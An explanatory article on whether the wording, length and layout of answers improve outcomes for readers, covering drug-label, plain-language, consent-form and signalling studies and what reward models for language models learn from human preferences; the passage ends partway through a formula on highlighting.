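# When the presentation of an answer improves outcomes for the person being helped

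## What does it mean for presentation to cause a better outcome?

The presentation of an answer is how it conveys information: its wording, length, layout, number format, tone and stated confidence. Researchers in medicine, education and risk communication study it because readers often misunderstand accurate information. In a Swedish test reported in *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* (Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues, 2021), interviewers handed 492 people aged 77 or older a box of aspirin and asked how many times a day they could take it. Although the instructions were in front of them, 31% gave a wrong answer. More recently, companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have had reason to care about presentation too, because they train these models partly on people's judgements of answers, which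 reflect presentation as well as substance.

Good presentation may make readers better off. It may also just turn up in the same places as other things that do.

### One instruction, two labels

Suppose one pharmacy label reads "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily" and another reads "Take 2 tablets in the morning and 2 tablets at bedtime". Both mean four tablets a day.

The content of a label is the information it gives about which drug to take, how much, and how often. Presentation is how the label expresses that content. The outcome is what happens to the patient, such as whether she can state the right dose, whether she takes it, or whether her blood pressure falls. Approval is her rating of a label or her choice between two labels. A researcher can record approval without finding out what she does with the tablets.

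The two labels differ slightly in content. A patient could follow the first by taking her tablets at eight in the morning and at noon, which the second rules out. Replacing "two" with "2" comes closer to changing only the presentation, but most changes people would bother to make also alter the content a little, as the bedtime label does.

People can prefer a presentation that doesn't improve their outcomes. In a 2010 study by Law, which the review *Evaluation of the design and structure of electronic medication labels* summarises, 366 patients (82.8%) preferred new labels to the existing ones. About 40% listed a table of times as an advantage, and 27.9% mentioned the stated reason for taking the drug. So patients were partly approving of extra content, and their preference is not evidence that anyone took the right dose.

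### Why clear answers can look better

Suppose the clear answers in a collection seem to do better than the unclear ones. At least three causal explanations are possible, and more than one can be true at once.

The first is confounding. A confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither causes the other. An author's care is one example, because careful authors revise their sentences and also check their facts. Clear answers would therefore succeed more often even if their wording had no effect on the outcome, because they come disproportionately from people who got the facts right.

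Scientific writing offers a plausible real case. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post before peer review, and scored the complexity of their prose from sentence length and syllables per word. Among recent papers, more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue if the paper showed no sign of help from a language model, and a lower chance if it did. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

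The reversal suggests that complex prose did not itself make papers better. Command of a subject may have produced both the elaborate prose and the good research, until software made such prose easy to produce. The evidence is only suggestive, because Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have identified a cause, they detect the use of language models imperfectly and from abstracts alone, and they measure complexity, which is not the same as clarity. Publication also depends on reviewers' judgment, so it is closer to approval than to an outcome for readers.

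Clear wording may also win approval without affecting the outcome. A patient may like a tidy label and still take the wrong dose. When this happens, the wording produces a gap in ratings but not in measured outcomes, and people then mistake the gap in ratings for a gap in outcomes. Whether people can tell which presentation helps them is a separate question.

In mediation, unlike confounding, presentation does cause the better outcome, through intermediate steps called mediators. Clear wording improves understanding, which improves the decision, which improves the outcome. An analyst measuring this effect should compare answers by equally careful authors, because an author's care is a confounder that can distort the comparison. But the analyst should not compare only readers who understood equally well, because clear wording helps by improving understanding, and that comparison would remove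 the effect.

### The effect to estimate

The quantity of interest is

E[Y | do(S=1), C] − E[Y | do(S=0), C]

Y is the outcome, for instance 1 if the reader takes the right dose and 0 if not. S is the presentation, with 1 for clear and 0 for unclear. C is the content, which is the same in both terms. E[...] means the average, and the vertical bar means "given". The do(...) notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an intervention, in which someone sets the presentation to clear or unclear regardless of what the author would have written. The expression is the change in the average outcome when someone changes an answer's presentation but not what it asserts.

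Without the do(...), E[Y | S=1] is just the average outcome among answers that happen to be clear. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) explains this distinction for questions such as whether polite complaints get faster replies. Polite complaints may differ from rude ones in topic or length, so the difference in average reply time can reflect those factors as well as politeness. An analyst who can observe every confounder can correct for this by grouping texts with the same confounder values, taking the difference within each group, and averaging the differences over the groups.

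Pryzant and colleagues also distinguish the property a writer intends from the one a reader perceives. The outcome depends on the reader's perception, so the intended and perceived properties have the same effect only if readers perceive what the writer meant. Intended and perceived clarity can easily differ. A specialist may try to write plainly and still confuse readers, so an experimenter has to check that readers find the "clear" version clear.

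### An invented example

In this invented example, careful authors write 100 answers, 80 of them clear, and careless authors write another 100, 20 of them clear. One reader uses each answer. Readers succeed with 90% of the careful authors' answers and 50% of the careless authors' answers. These rates assume that clarity makes no difference. The last column shows what changes if clarity itself adds 10 percentage points.

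| Invented answers | Number | Successes if clarity does nothing | Successes if clarity adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, careful author | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| Clear, careless author | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| **All clear answers** | **100** | **82** | **92** |
| Unclear, careful author | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Unclear, careless author | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| **All unclear answers** | **100** | **58** | **58** |

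In the third column, clear answers succeed 82% of the time and unclear ones 58%, even though clarity has no effect on success. The 24-point gap arises entirely because careful authors wrote four fifths of the clear answers but only one fifth of the unclear ones.

In the last column the gap is 34 points, of which clarity causes 10. We can't work out that split from the totals alone, but we can if we know which authors were careful. Readers succeed with 100% of careful authors' clear answers and 90% of their unclear ones, and with 60% and 50% of careless authors' answers, so the difference is 10 points in both groups. Real answers, however, aren't labeled by how careful the author was.

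### Randomised rewriting

To avoid this problem, a researcher can take all 200 answers, prepare a clear and an unclear version of each with the same content, and choose at random which version a reader gets. The author's care then has no effect on which version that is, so both groups of readers receive the same mix of careful and careless work. With the invented numbers, clear versions succeed 80% of the time on average (halfway between 100% and 60%) and unclear versions 70%. The experiment recovers the 10 points without anyone having to measure care or even think of it, which is the main reason to trust a randomised rewrite over any comparison of answers as their authors wrote them.

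Wolf, Davis and colleagues ran something close to this test on medicine labels. In *A Patient-Centered Prescription Drug Label to Promote Appropriate Medication Use and Adherence*, they randomly assigned 845 patients with diabetes or high blood pressure to standard labels or to redesigned ones that named the times of day. After nine months, 85.9% of patients with the new label could correctly describe how to take all their medicines, compared with 77.4% of those with the standard one. There had been no clear difference at three months, and many patients had dropped out by the end, so the evidence is decent but not overwhelming. Counts of the remaining pills showed no reliable overall gain in how faithfully patients took them. A label can improve patients' ability to describe a regimen without improving how well they follow it.

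The redesigned label also had larger type, more white space, a coloured box and a small graphic. Randomisation supports the conclusion that the redesign as a whole improved correct use at nine months but, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show how much the wording contributed.

Comparisons are weaker evidence about presentation when the content also differs. In one set of interviews that Maghroudi and colleagues review, 90% of patients correctly interpreted an instruction to take one tablet in the morning and one at 5 p.m., compared with 83% for "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". The explicit times may well have helped, but the second instruction also prescribes twice as many tablets and gives the patient more numbers to keep apart.

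### Why content will not stay fixed

Simplifying a text often means adding to it, because readers need explanations of unfamiliar concepts as well as easier words (*Elaborative Simplification*, 2020). In *Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion*, Wu, Sheffield and colleagues (2023) collected 1,300 such additions and treated each as the answer to a question that the original text left open. If a reader does better with a version that defines "antacid", the improvement may come from the added content rather than the presentation.

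Rewrites can also lose information. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Even with a prompt that asked for accuracy, three of the models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) stated broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. Those models are several generations old, and a summary has to cut more than a rewrite does, so the rate for careful rewriting today could be much lower. This kind of error still matters, because dropping a qualifier such as "in adults under 65" makes a sentence shorter and easier to read but less accurate. An experiment that compared the shortened sentence with the original would measure only the combined effect of the gain in clarity and the loss of accuracy.

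Small unrequested changes in a rewrite can make a harmless feature look harmful. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to begin with a consonant. The first letter should not affect how a program scores the quality of the text. But GPT-4o also corrected the typos, so the rewrites scored higher and an opening vowel appeared to lower the score. Reber and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each result to begin with a vowel again, and compared the two rewritten versions. Neither contained the typos, and the apparent effect fell to about zero.

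The method works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and so cancel out. That assumption is reasonable for typing errors but doubtful for clarity, because a rewriter who makes a text clearer will tend to add definitions, and one who makes it murkier will tend to drop them.

*AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026) points out a deeper obstacle, which is that nobody can observe the same text with and without a feature, because the feature is part of the text. A researcher can only compare different texts that are similar in other respects, and has to decide which respects matter. Two versions written by hand can match closely enough that the difference in outcomes comes from the feature under study (internal validity), but the result may not hold for other texts. Results from a large random sample of clear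 and unclear texts generalise better (external validity), but such a sample brings back the correlations that the researcher wanted to remove.

Statistical adjustment has a version of the same problem. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) shows that isolating the effect of one feature requires a good approximation of all the other language in the text, and that omissions bias the result. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) shows that a richer approximation can also fail, because a detailed enough description of a text reveals whether it has the feature, which leaves no comparable texts without the feature.

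Let R be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve in detecting the feature from the description. Then the share of texts whose probability of having the feature, given the description, lies between 10% and 90% is at most R divided by 0.1. If a classifier can tell clear from unclear texts with 1% error, at most a tenth of the texts fall in that range. Neubrander and colleagues remove the words that define the feature before they compute the description. This suits a property like positive sentiment, which is conveyed mostly by words such as "loved" and "hated". But clarity depends on the order and length of everything in a text, so there is no short list of words to remove.

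Studies do not always need to separate presentation perfectly from content. *Text-Transport* (2023) distinguishes the isolated effect of a feature from its natural effect, which includes the effect of whatever usually comes with it. For example, optimistic writing nearly always carries positive emotion, so it would be odd to study optimism without that emotion. Similarly, a hospital that wants better leaflets may not care whether the plain words or the added definitions improve outcomes. But the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to claim that wording alone changes outcomes, or that it never does.

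### What a language model learns from people's choices

Language model developers regularly have to take a position on that claim. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

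The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, give in this form:

P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the question, A and B are the two answers, r(x, A) is the score of answer A, and exp is the exponential function, which turns any score into a positive number. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over the recorded choices. The penalty for each choice, −log P, is about 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by one point and about 1.31 when it trails by one.

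This procedure does not measure Y. The data record which answer the judge picked, but not whether the person then took the right dose. If clear answers tend to win, their scores rise in the same way whether clarity signals a careful author, pleases the judge or helps the reader understand.

Researchers who worry about the first two possibilities often assume, without testing it, that presentation doesn't affect the quality of an answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that true quality depends only on attributes such as factuality and relevance. It classes length and formatting as spurious, meaning that they correlate with people's preferences without determining quality. Yang and colleagues likewise treat length and stylistic bias as irrelevant to the true reward. The assumption is sensible wherever presentation merely accompanies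 good content or sways the judge. Under mediation it is false, and debiasing methods, which keep chosen features from affecting the score, then remove credit for real help. In the invented example, a developer who cancelled all 34 points of the clear answers' advantage would be right to remove 24 of them but would also remove 10 that reflect real help.

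## Does plainer wording help people understand?

In tests with real texts, people usually understand the plain version better than the original. The improvement was about 4 percentage points in a large trial with mixed texts, about 20 with hospital reports, and 33 in a small trial of medical abbreviations. Much of this variation seems to depend on what made the original hard to understand.

### Unfamiliar words

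Grossman Liu, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension*, tested whether spelling out abbreviations helps patients understand clinical text. At three US hospitals, they randomly assigned 60 patients with heart failure to read text containing either ten common abbreviations or the full terms. Patients who read the abbreviations understood 62% of them, while those who read the full terms understood 95%. Only 20% of those who saw "HF" knew that it meant heart failure, the condition they all had, while everyone who saw the full term understood it.

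Spelling out abbreviations did little for the easiest and hardest terms. Almost everyone already knew "hrs". Only 53% of patients understood "myocardial infarction" (a heart attack), compared with 37% for "MI", and with 30 patients in each group that difference could easily be chance. So a substitution helps when the reader doesn't know the original term but does know its replacement.

The trial was small, and 12 patients in the full-term group had graduate degrees, compared with 6 in the other group, though this is unlikely to explain a 33-point gap. The trial gives unusually clear evidence about presentation because "HTN" and "hypertension" mean the same thing. Grossman Liu and colleagues did not test whether patients who understood the terms made better decisions.

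### Sentences that strain memory

A reader who knows every word can still lose track of a sentence, because she has to keep the subject in working memory until she reaches the verb, and working memory holds only a small amount of information at once. Contracts often put a long definition between the subject and verb, a structure linguists call centre-embedding. In an example from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Objection, no one can understand what you're saying*, 22 words of definition separate "any payment or benefit by the Company" from "would be subject to excise tax". The plain version completes the sentence first, then gives the definition in separate sentences.

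*Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) reports two experiments in which 184 people read contract excerpts with or without features common in legal writing. Recall and understanding improved most when definitions were moved out of the middle of sentences. Replacing rare words with common ones, such as "lessee" with "tenant", also helped. Passive verbs and passages in capitals, which people often complain about, did not make the excerpts harder to understand.

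According to MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese*, people without legal training typically recalled about 38% of an original excerpt and 45% to 50% of a plain one. The same researchers later tested more than 100 lawyers, who recalled about 45% of the original and just over 50% of the plain version. The lawyers already knew the legal concepts, so unfamiliar concepts can't fully explain why contracts are hard. Martínez (2024), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity*, attributes most of the difficulty to the limits of working memory. An earlier experiment, *What did I sign?*, found no sign that the benefit of plain English depended on readers' experience with language.

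Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, thinks the study of lawyers made it too easy for the simplified contracts to do better. In Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, he examines one pair of excerpts. The original contained "scienter" (knowledge of wrongdoing), a word he found in only 13 contracts filed with the US financial regulator over 60 days, compared with 3,742 for "negligence". He regards the "simple" version as ordinary legalese. If that pair is typical, the study overstates how much readers of a normal contract would gain from easier words. His objection is weaker for embedded definitions, because embedding is common in real legal documents. *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024) reports that earlier research found embedded clauses about twice as often in contracts and federal laws as in other kinds of writing.

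### Links the text leaves out

Readers also have to work out how one statement relates to the next. In an example from *Beyond Readability* (Smith, Hetzel and colleagues, 2011), a mother mentions that her daughter is always thirsty, and the doctor asks "if she had recently lost weight". A reader who doesn't know that thirst and weight loss are both symptoms of type 1 diabetes may not see why the doctor asks, or that "she" is the daughter.

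Researchers call a text cohesive when it makes the links between its ideas explicit. A writer can make a text more cohesive by repeating a key word from the previous sentence, adding a connective such as "because", or supplying background the reader may lack.

Readability formulas ignore all this. One of the best known, Flesch Reading Ease, gives higher scores to easier texts:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

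Editing a text to raise its readability score can make it harder to understand. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, "She lost weight because her blood sugar was high" scores about 94, and "She lost weight. Her blood sugar was high" scores about 108. The second version scores higher because its sentences and words are shorter on average, but without "because", a reader who knows nothing about diabetes may not realise that the two facts are connected.

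The formula also measures the difficulty of words poorly. Smith and colleagues point out that "hospitalization" is long, but anyone who knows what a hospital is understands it, whereas "gene" is short and refers to something complicated.

Smith and colleagues asked 80 staff and students at an American university to read and then retell a description of a diabetes trial and a doctor's notes from a cardiology visit. Some people read the original texts, some read the originals with definitions of difficult words, and some read versions with the logical gaps filled in. People who read the filled-in version of the doctor's notes recalled more than those who read the original, even when the original came with definitions. For the trial description, neither change improved recall. Neither change clearly improved answers to open-ended questions or reduced errors for either text. Filling in the gaps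 also took a lot of text. One filled-in version had 1,219 words, compared with 326 in the original, so it's hard to attribute the small gain to presentation.

### Google's trial of automatic rewriting

Language models have made this kind of rewriting cheap, and with it much larger experiments. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, built a system at Google that aims to simplify a text while losing as little information as possible. They avoided readability formulas, partly because changes in the scores track people's own ratings of ease only loosely. Instead, they used several versions of Gemini, Google's language model, in a loop:

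1. One model rewrites 123 short texts, averaging 62 words, by following a written prompt.
2. Another model rates the readability of each rewrite from 1 to 10. The team had tuned this model against human ratings of 129 pairs of texts.
3. Another model checks fidelity. It breaks the original into separate claims, looks for each one in the rewrite, and lists anything in the rewrite that matches no claim in the original.
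4. Another model revises the prompt, and the loop starts again.

The fidelity check assigns penalty points. A false addition or a factual distortion costs 4 points and a serious loss of fidelity 3. A missing claim or a lost nuance costs 2, while a lost detail, an off-topic addition or a minor distortion costs 1. The system then scores each prompt as

average readability − average penalty points ÷ 10

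Under this weighting, a one-point gain in readability would offset the omission of five entire claims, which seems lenient. The team chose the weights using its own judgement of how bad each error is, and stopped after 824 rounds, when the scores levelled off.

Guidroz and colleagues then tested the system on 4,563 people (the paper's tables add up to 4,813) with 31 new texts from six subject areas. Each person read the texts from one area and answered two five-option multiple-choice questions about each text. The team excluded people with a background in their assigned area and randomly assigned the participants to six arms. Three arms were open-book, meaning that people could look at the text while answering. One of these arms saw the original, one saw the simplified version and one saw both. The other three arms used the same materials but were closed-book.

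When readers could look at the text while answering, accuracy was 44.3% with the original and 48.2% with the simplified version, a gain of 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). When the text was hidden, accuracy was up to about 9 points lower for both versions, but it was still about 4 points higher with the simplified one, so simplifying the text seems to have helped people remember the material as well as find answers in it. Accuracy was low in all groups, perhaps because paid survey-takers have a reason to hurry.

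The average hides large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Clear rise in confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical articles | 14.6 | Yes |
| Finance | 5.5 | Yes |
| Aerospace and computer science | 3.8 | No |
| Law | 3.5 | Yes |
| Biology | None reported | Yes |
| Literature and philosophy | None reported | Yes |

The pattern resembles the one for abbreviations. The biomedical articles were full of terms that lay readers don't know, such as "alcohol-induced locomotor stimulation", which became "movement caused by alcohol". The biology texts included a passage by Darwin, who wrote long sentences but used mostly familiar words.

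The three questions with the largest gains (38, 28 and 28 points) all came from the biomedical articles. For the question with the 38-point gain, the original text uses the term "diffuse interstitial fibrosis" to describe a lung condition. The rewrite adds that fibrosis is scarring, and the correct answer mentions scarring. The researchers wrote the questions without seeing the rewrites, so they didn't tailor the questions to the added explanations. But because the original never defines fibrosis as scarring, the 14.6 points measure the combined effect of easier wording and added definitions.

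The results are mixed in biology and literature, where readers became more confident without a clear gain in accuracy. This may be partly because easy reading feels like understanding. *From complexity to clarity* discusses research suggesting that people tend to prefer simple wording because it feels better to read.

Simplification may still have improved accuracy in those subjects. The confidence interval for the biomedical gain is about 12 points wide, and with similar numbers of readers in biology, the trial could easily have missed a gain of 3 or 4 points. The results also do not establish that readers became overconfident, which depends on calibration, the match between their confidence and the share of their answers that were right. But Guidroz and colleagues are right to call confidence a poor proxy for comprehension, since a developer who asked only whether readers felt surer would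 have counted biology as a success.

### Hospital reports

Plainer wording should help most with texts that doctors write for other doctors, and Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) did find a much larger effect there. For *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, they had ChatGPT rewrite four German medical reports (MRI, CT, surgical and pathology) and a discharge summary for a reading age of 11 to 12. They randomly assigned 576 patients without medical training to read one document, either in the original or the simplified version. Those who read the originals answered 62.2% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 82.2% for those who read the simplified versions.

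The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of participants. The overall test (p = 0.023) compares five document averages with five others. Because there was only one document of each type, it is hard to know how well the result would carry over to other MRI reports or discharge summaries. The tests for individual documents treat each answer as if it came from a different person, but for the MRI report, 88 people gave 352 answers. Someone who misunderstands one part of a report will probably misunderstand others, so these tests overstate how certain the result is. Only 439 of the 576 participants completed the comprehension questions.

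Even so, these problems are unlikely to account for the whole effect. Scores rose for all five documents, and for four of them by about 18 points or more. The score for the pathology report rose only from 51.3% to 61.2%, which could be chance, even though its Flesch score had improved along with the others. Stephan and colleagues suspect that the report's specialised terms and abstract diagnostic categories are hard to put into everyday language.

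Plainer wording can also help readers who struggle less with technical terms than with metaphors and unstated implications, as autistic people often do. In *Improving Reading in Adolescents and Adults With High-Functioning Autism*, Cerga-Pashoja, Gaete and colleagues (2019) tested software called Open Book with 243 autistic people in the UK, Spain and Bulgaria. The software shortened sentences, replaced idioms and explained rare words, and clinical teams then edited the results. Each person read three original and three simplified texts, so differences between people don't affect the comparison. They answered an average of 10.0 questions correctly for the originals and 11.2 for the simplified texts, out of a possible 18 for adults and 12 for adolescents.

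### Do plain versions leave things out?

A plain version of a text might be easier to understand only because it contains less. The experiments provide some evidence against this explanation. Guidroz and colleagues based their questions on the original texts, so leaving out the relevant facts should have lowered scores, but scores rose on average. However, two questions can't cover everything in a text. Scores on some questions also fell after simplification, and the researchers could not tell whether chance or a distorted rewrite was the cause.

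Some of the rewrites are wrong. One original calls a lung condition "increasingly recognized", which Gemini changed to "becoming more common", but doctors may just have got better at spotting it. Another original reports a 9% response rate in solid tumours for CAR T-cell therapy, which uses a patient's own immune cells against cancer. The rewrite gives 9% as the success rate "overall". The therapy works far better against some blood cancers, so the rewrite could badly mislead a patient who has one of those. Researchers have found that language models' summaries also tend to broaden claims in this way. No test question covered either error, so a text can raise comprehension scores and still mislead people.

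To look for lost information more directly, Stephan and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify each report ten times and compared every version with a checklist of the original's findings, diagnoses and procedures. No version left out any item. However, a checklist is less likely to reveal a shift in meaning, like the one from "recognized" to "common", than an omission, and independent medical experts did not examine every version in detail. Both teams used models that are now well out of date, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes of this kind.

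In law, the stronger form of the objection is that precise rules need complicated sentences. Martínez and colleagues tested this in their 2024 paper by asking 80 people to write laws against particular crimes and also to describe such laws informally, as if for tourists. The content was about equally complex, but people embedded more clauses when they wrote the laws, apparently because they thought laws should sound that way. Lawyers in the earlier study also rated plain contracts as no less enforceable than the originals. Adams dismisses that rating, arguing that two versions with the same meaning are equally enforceable whatever lawyers think. He has a point, but someone still has to check whether each rewrite keeps the original meaning.

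A reader who has both the original and the plain version is better protected. Guidroz and colleagues suggest that people could highlight a difficult passage on a web page and get a plain version, with the original still visible.

### Readers who already know the subject

Google's trial excluded people who knew the subject, and the case for explicit text is weakest for those readers. In the 1996 paper *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, McNamara, Eileen Kintsch, Songer and Walter Kintsch gave school students one of four versions of a biology text. The versions differed in how explicitly they linked neighbouring sentences and how clearly they tied the sections to the overall topic. Students who knew little biology did better with the explicit text, but those who knew more understood the material more deeply when they read the less explicit one.

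The proposed reason is that filling a gap in a text makes a student connect the new material to what she already knows, but a student who knows too little to fill it gets stuck. On this basis, Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022) advises, for example, leaving out some uses of "therefore" in teaching materials so that students make the connection themselves. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews research showing more generally that the best teaching method depends on how much the learner already knows.

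Later studies make the finding look narrower. In a 2007 study of 143 college students by O'Reilly and McNamara, the less explicit text helped only less skilled readers who knew the subject well. Skilled readers with the same knowledge did better with the explicit text. In *Comprehension challenges in the fourth grade*, children who knew more understood stories better when the links were less explicit. That study, which McNamara also worked on, suggests that adding connectives to a hard text is unlikely to help young readers without added explanations.

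The preliminary analysis in *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* found that prior knowledge strongly affected comprehension but that making texts more or less cohesive had no overall effect. This is limited evidence against the 1996 result, because gains for some readers and losses for others can cancel out. Still, the benefit of leaving gaps in a text seems to depend on the reader's knowledge, the reader's skill and the type of text, and a writer can rarely be sure of all three.

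The finding that lawyers recalled more from plain contracts is probably consistent with McNamara and colleagues' result, even though lawyers know a lot about contracts, because the texts were difficult in different ways. A student learns some biology by working out why one biological process leads to another, but a lawyer who has to read past 22 words of definition to find the verb learns nothing about the contract and has less attention left for what it requires.

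## Do length, headings and layout change what readers take in?

Before joining a clinical trial, people read a consent form that explains what will happen and what could go wrong. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms for the same stroke-prevention study. The researchers randomly assigned 334 US adults to read one of the forms and imagine being patients deciding whether to take part. Participants then answered 14 questions without looking back at the text.

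| Form | Words | Pages | Reading level (US school grade) | Correct answers | Felt well or very well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (the original) | 7,080 | 21 | 10.7 | 65.7% | 93.2% |
| Medium | 3,941 | 14 | 6.0 | 79.3% | 96.2% |
| Short | 1,376 | 3 | 5.3 | 69.3% | 95.9% |

Readers of the short form scored 10 points lower than readers of the medium form (p = 0.006). Wording and layout probably explain little of this gap, because the two forms had nearly the same reading level and both used tables and timelines. Cutting a document can leave readers worse off even when every sentence stays easy to read. But readers of the short form may have lost marks because it omitted some of the tested facts or mentioned them only in passing. Of those who read the short form, 14.5% wanted more about the study's procedures, compared with 2.9% of those who read the long one.

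The gap between the medium and long forms is harder to interpret. The team cut the form from 7,080 words to 3,941 by removing repetition and shortening sentences. They also replaced words such as "reimbursed" with "getting paid back", put the risks in tables and added timelines of clinic visits. Any of these changes could have produced the 13.6-point gain. In the survey, 68.2% of medium-form readers correctly identified the drug's most common risk, compared with 31.1% of long-form readers. This hints that the tables helped, but the medium form also used plainer words.

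Emanuel and colleagues suspect that plain language and tables matter more than length. They may be right, but testing this would require a fourth form that used the plain language and tables but kept all the repetition.

Almost everyone felt well informed, including the long-form readers, who got a third of the questions wrong. The survey put a timer on each page to encourage full reading, but patients at home can skip pages, so they may understand even less of a 21-page form.

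### Length in a model's answers

Developers of language models have another reason to care about length, because reward models often give longer answers higher scores. Records of real conversations are weak evidence of whether the extra words help, since people with harder problems tend to get longer answers.

*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding. According to the paper, this shouldn't be read as cause and effect. Replies that elaborated on an idea in concrete terms were associated with more understanding, even after controlling for length. So if longer replies do harm students' understanding, the effect probably also depends on what the extra words contain.

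Conversations about finance show a more mixed pattern. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), longer answers were associated with less misunderstanding when the prose was difficult, perhaps because the extra text explained it. But easy prose seemed to become more demanding as it went on.

The experiment in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) only partly removes the confounding. In it, 24 professionals judged a model's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. Seven of the answers contained planted errors. The professionals rejected an estimated 54% of the medium-length wrong answers, compared with 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones.

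This second apparent result in favour of medium length is weak evidence, because the team sorted answers to different questions by word count instead of writing short, medium and long versions of the same answer. The three length groups contained only seven wrong answers between them, so each group covers just a few questions, and the medium answers may simply have contained more obvious mistakes. The longest answer was only 150 words, which many chatbot users would call short.

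Length can also affect trust. Steyvers and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Readers who take length as a sign of quality will trust some wrong answers too much.

### Headings, highlights and other signals

Headings, bold type, numbered steps and phrases such as "the main cause is" show readers how a text is organised or which parts matter most. Researchers call this signalling. It should help because readers otherwise have to find the main points and work out how they fit together while also trying to understand them. A good heading reduces that effort and leaves more working memory for the content.

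Signalling has a moderate effect in lessons. *A meta-analysis of how signaling affects learning with media* (Schneider, Beege, Nebel and Rey, 2018) pooled 103 studies and found that signals improved memory for the material by about 0.53 standard deviations and the ability to apply it to new problems by about 0.33. The average learner with signals remembered more than about 70% of learners without them, and did better than about 63% of them on new problems. Headings in a short written answer may well help less, because many of these lessons combined words with pictures or animation, where a learner can easily look at the wrong thing at the wrong moment.

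More elaborate layouts don't reliably help readers take in more. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) tested 454 people on privacy policies in several formats, including one in which the content unfolds as the reader scrolls. Average accuracy was between 72.7% and 78.1% in every format. The policy itself mattered far more than the format, with the odds of a correct answer almost five times as high for TikTok's policy as for OpenAI's.

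Guidance that helps novices can hinder experts, just as the more explicit biology text hindered students who knew more about the subject. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. One explanation is that experts spend effort reading guidance they don't need and reconciling it with what they already know.

In *A cornerstone of adaptivity* (2025), Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled 60 studies and found that learners with little prior knowledge did better with more assistance, by about 0.5 standard deviations, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less, by about 0.4. The assistance was usually something more substantial than a heading, such as a worked solution. An expert can skip a heading with almost no effort, but she has to read at least part of an explanation to know that she can skip it. So the result for knowledgeable learners is a stronger argument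 against unnecessary explanation than against clear headings.

Something similar may happen when people check a language model's work. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who said they immediately knew the answer to a problem judged the model's solution most accurately when it came with no explanation. This fits the expertise reversal effect but isn't a strong test of it, because the study relied on participants' ratings of their own familiarity and didn't assign expertise.

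### Highlighting that hides mistakes

Readers who look only at the highlighted or otherwise marked parts of an answer can miss errors elsewhere. *HoT* (2025) tested a method in which a language model highlights the key facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. The study used 120 highlighted answers, half of them wrong, and a copy of each without the highlights. It randomly assigned 63 students to see only highlighted or only plain answers, and gave them up to two minutes per answer to decide whether it was correct.

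Students who saw highlights took 47 seconds on average to decide, compared with 62 for students who saw plain text. They recognised more of the correct answers (84.5% versus 78.8%) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (54.8% versus 72.2%). The highlights seem to have made answers look well supported whether or not they were.

Whether highlighting improves accuracy overall therefore depends on how often the model is right. If p is the share of its answers that are correct, the change in the reader's accuracy, in percentage points, is

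5.7 × p − 17.4 × (1 − p)

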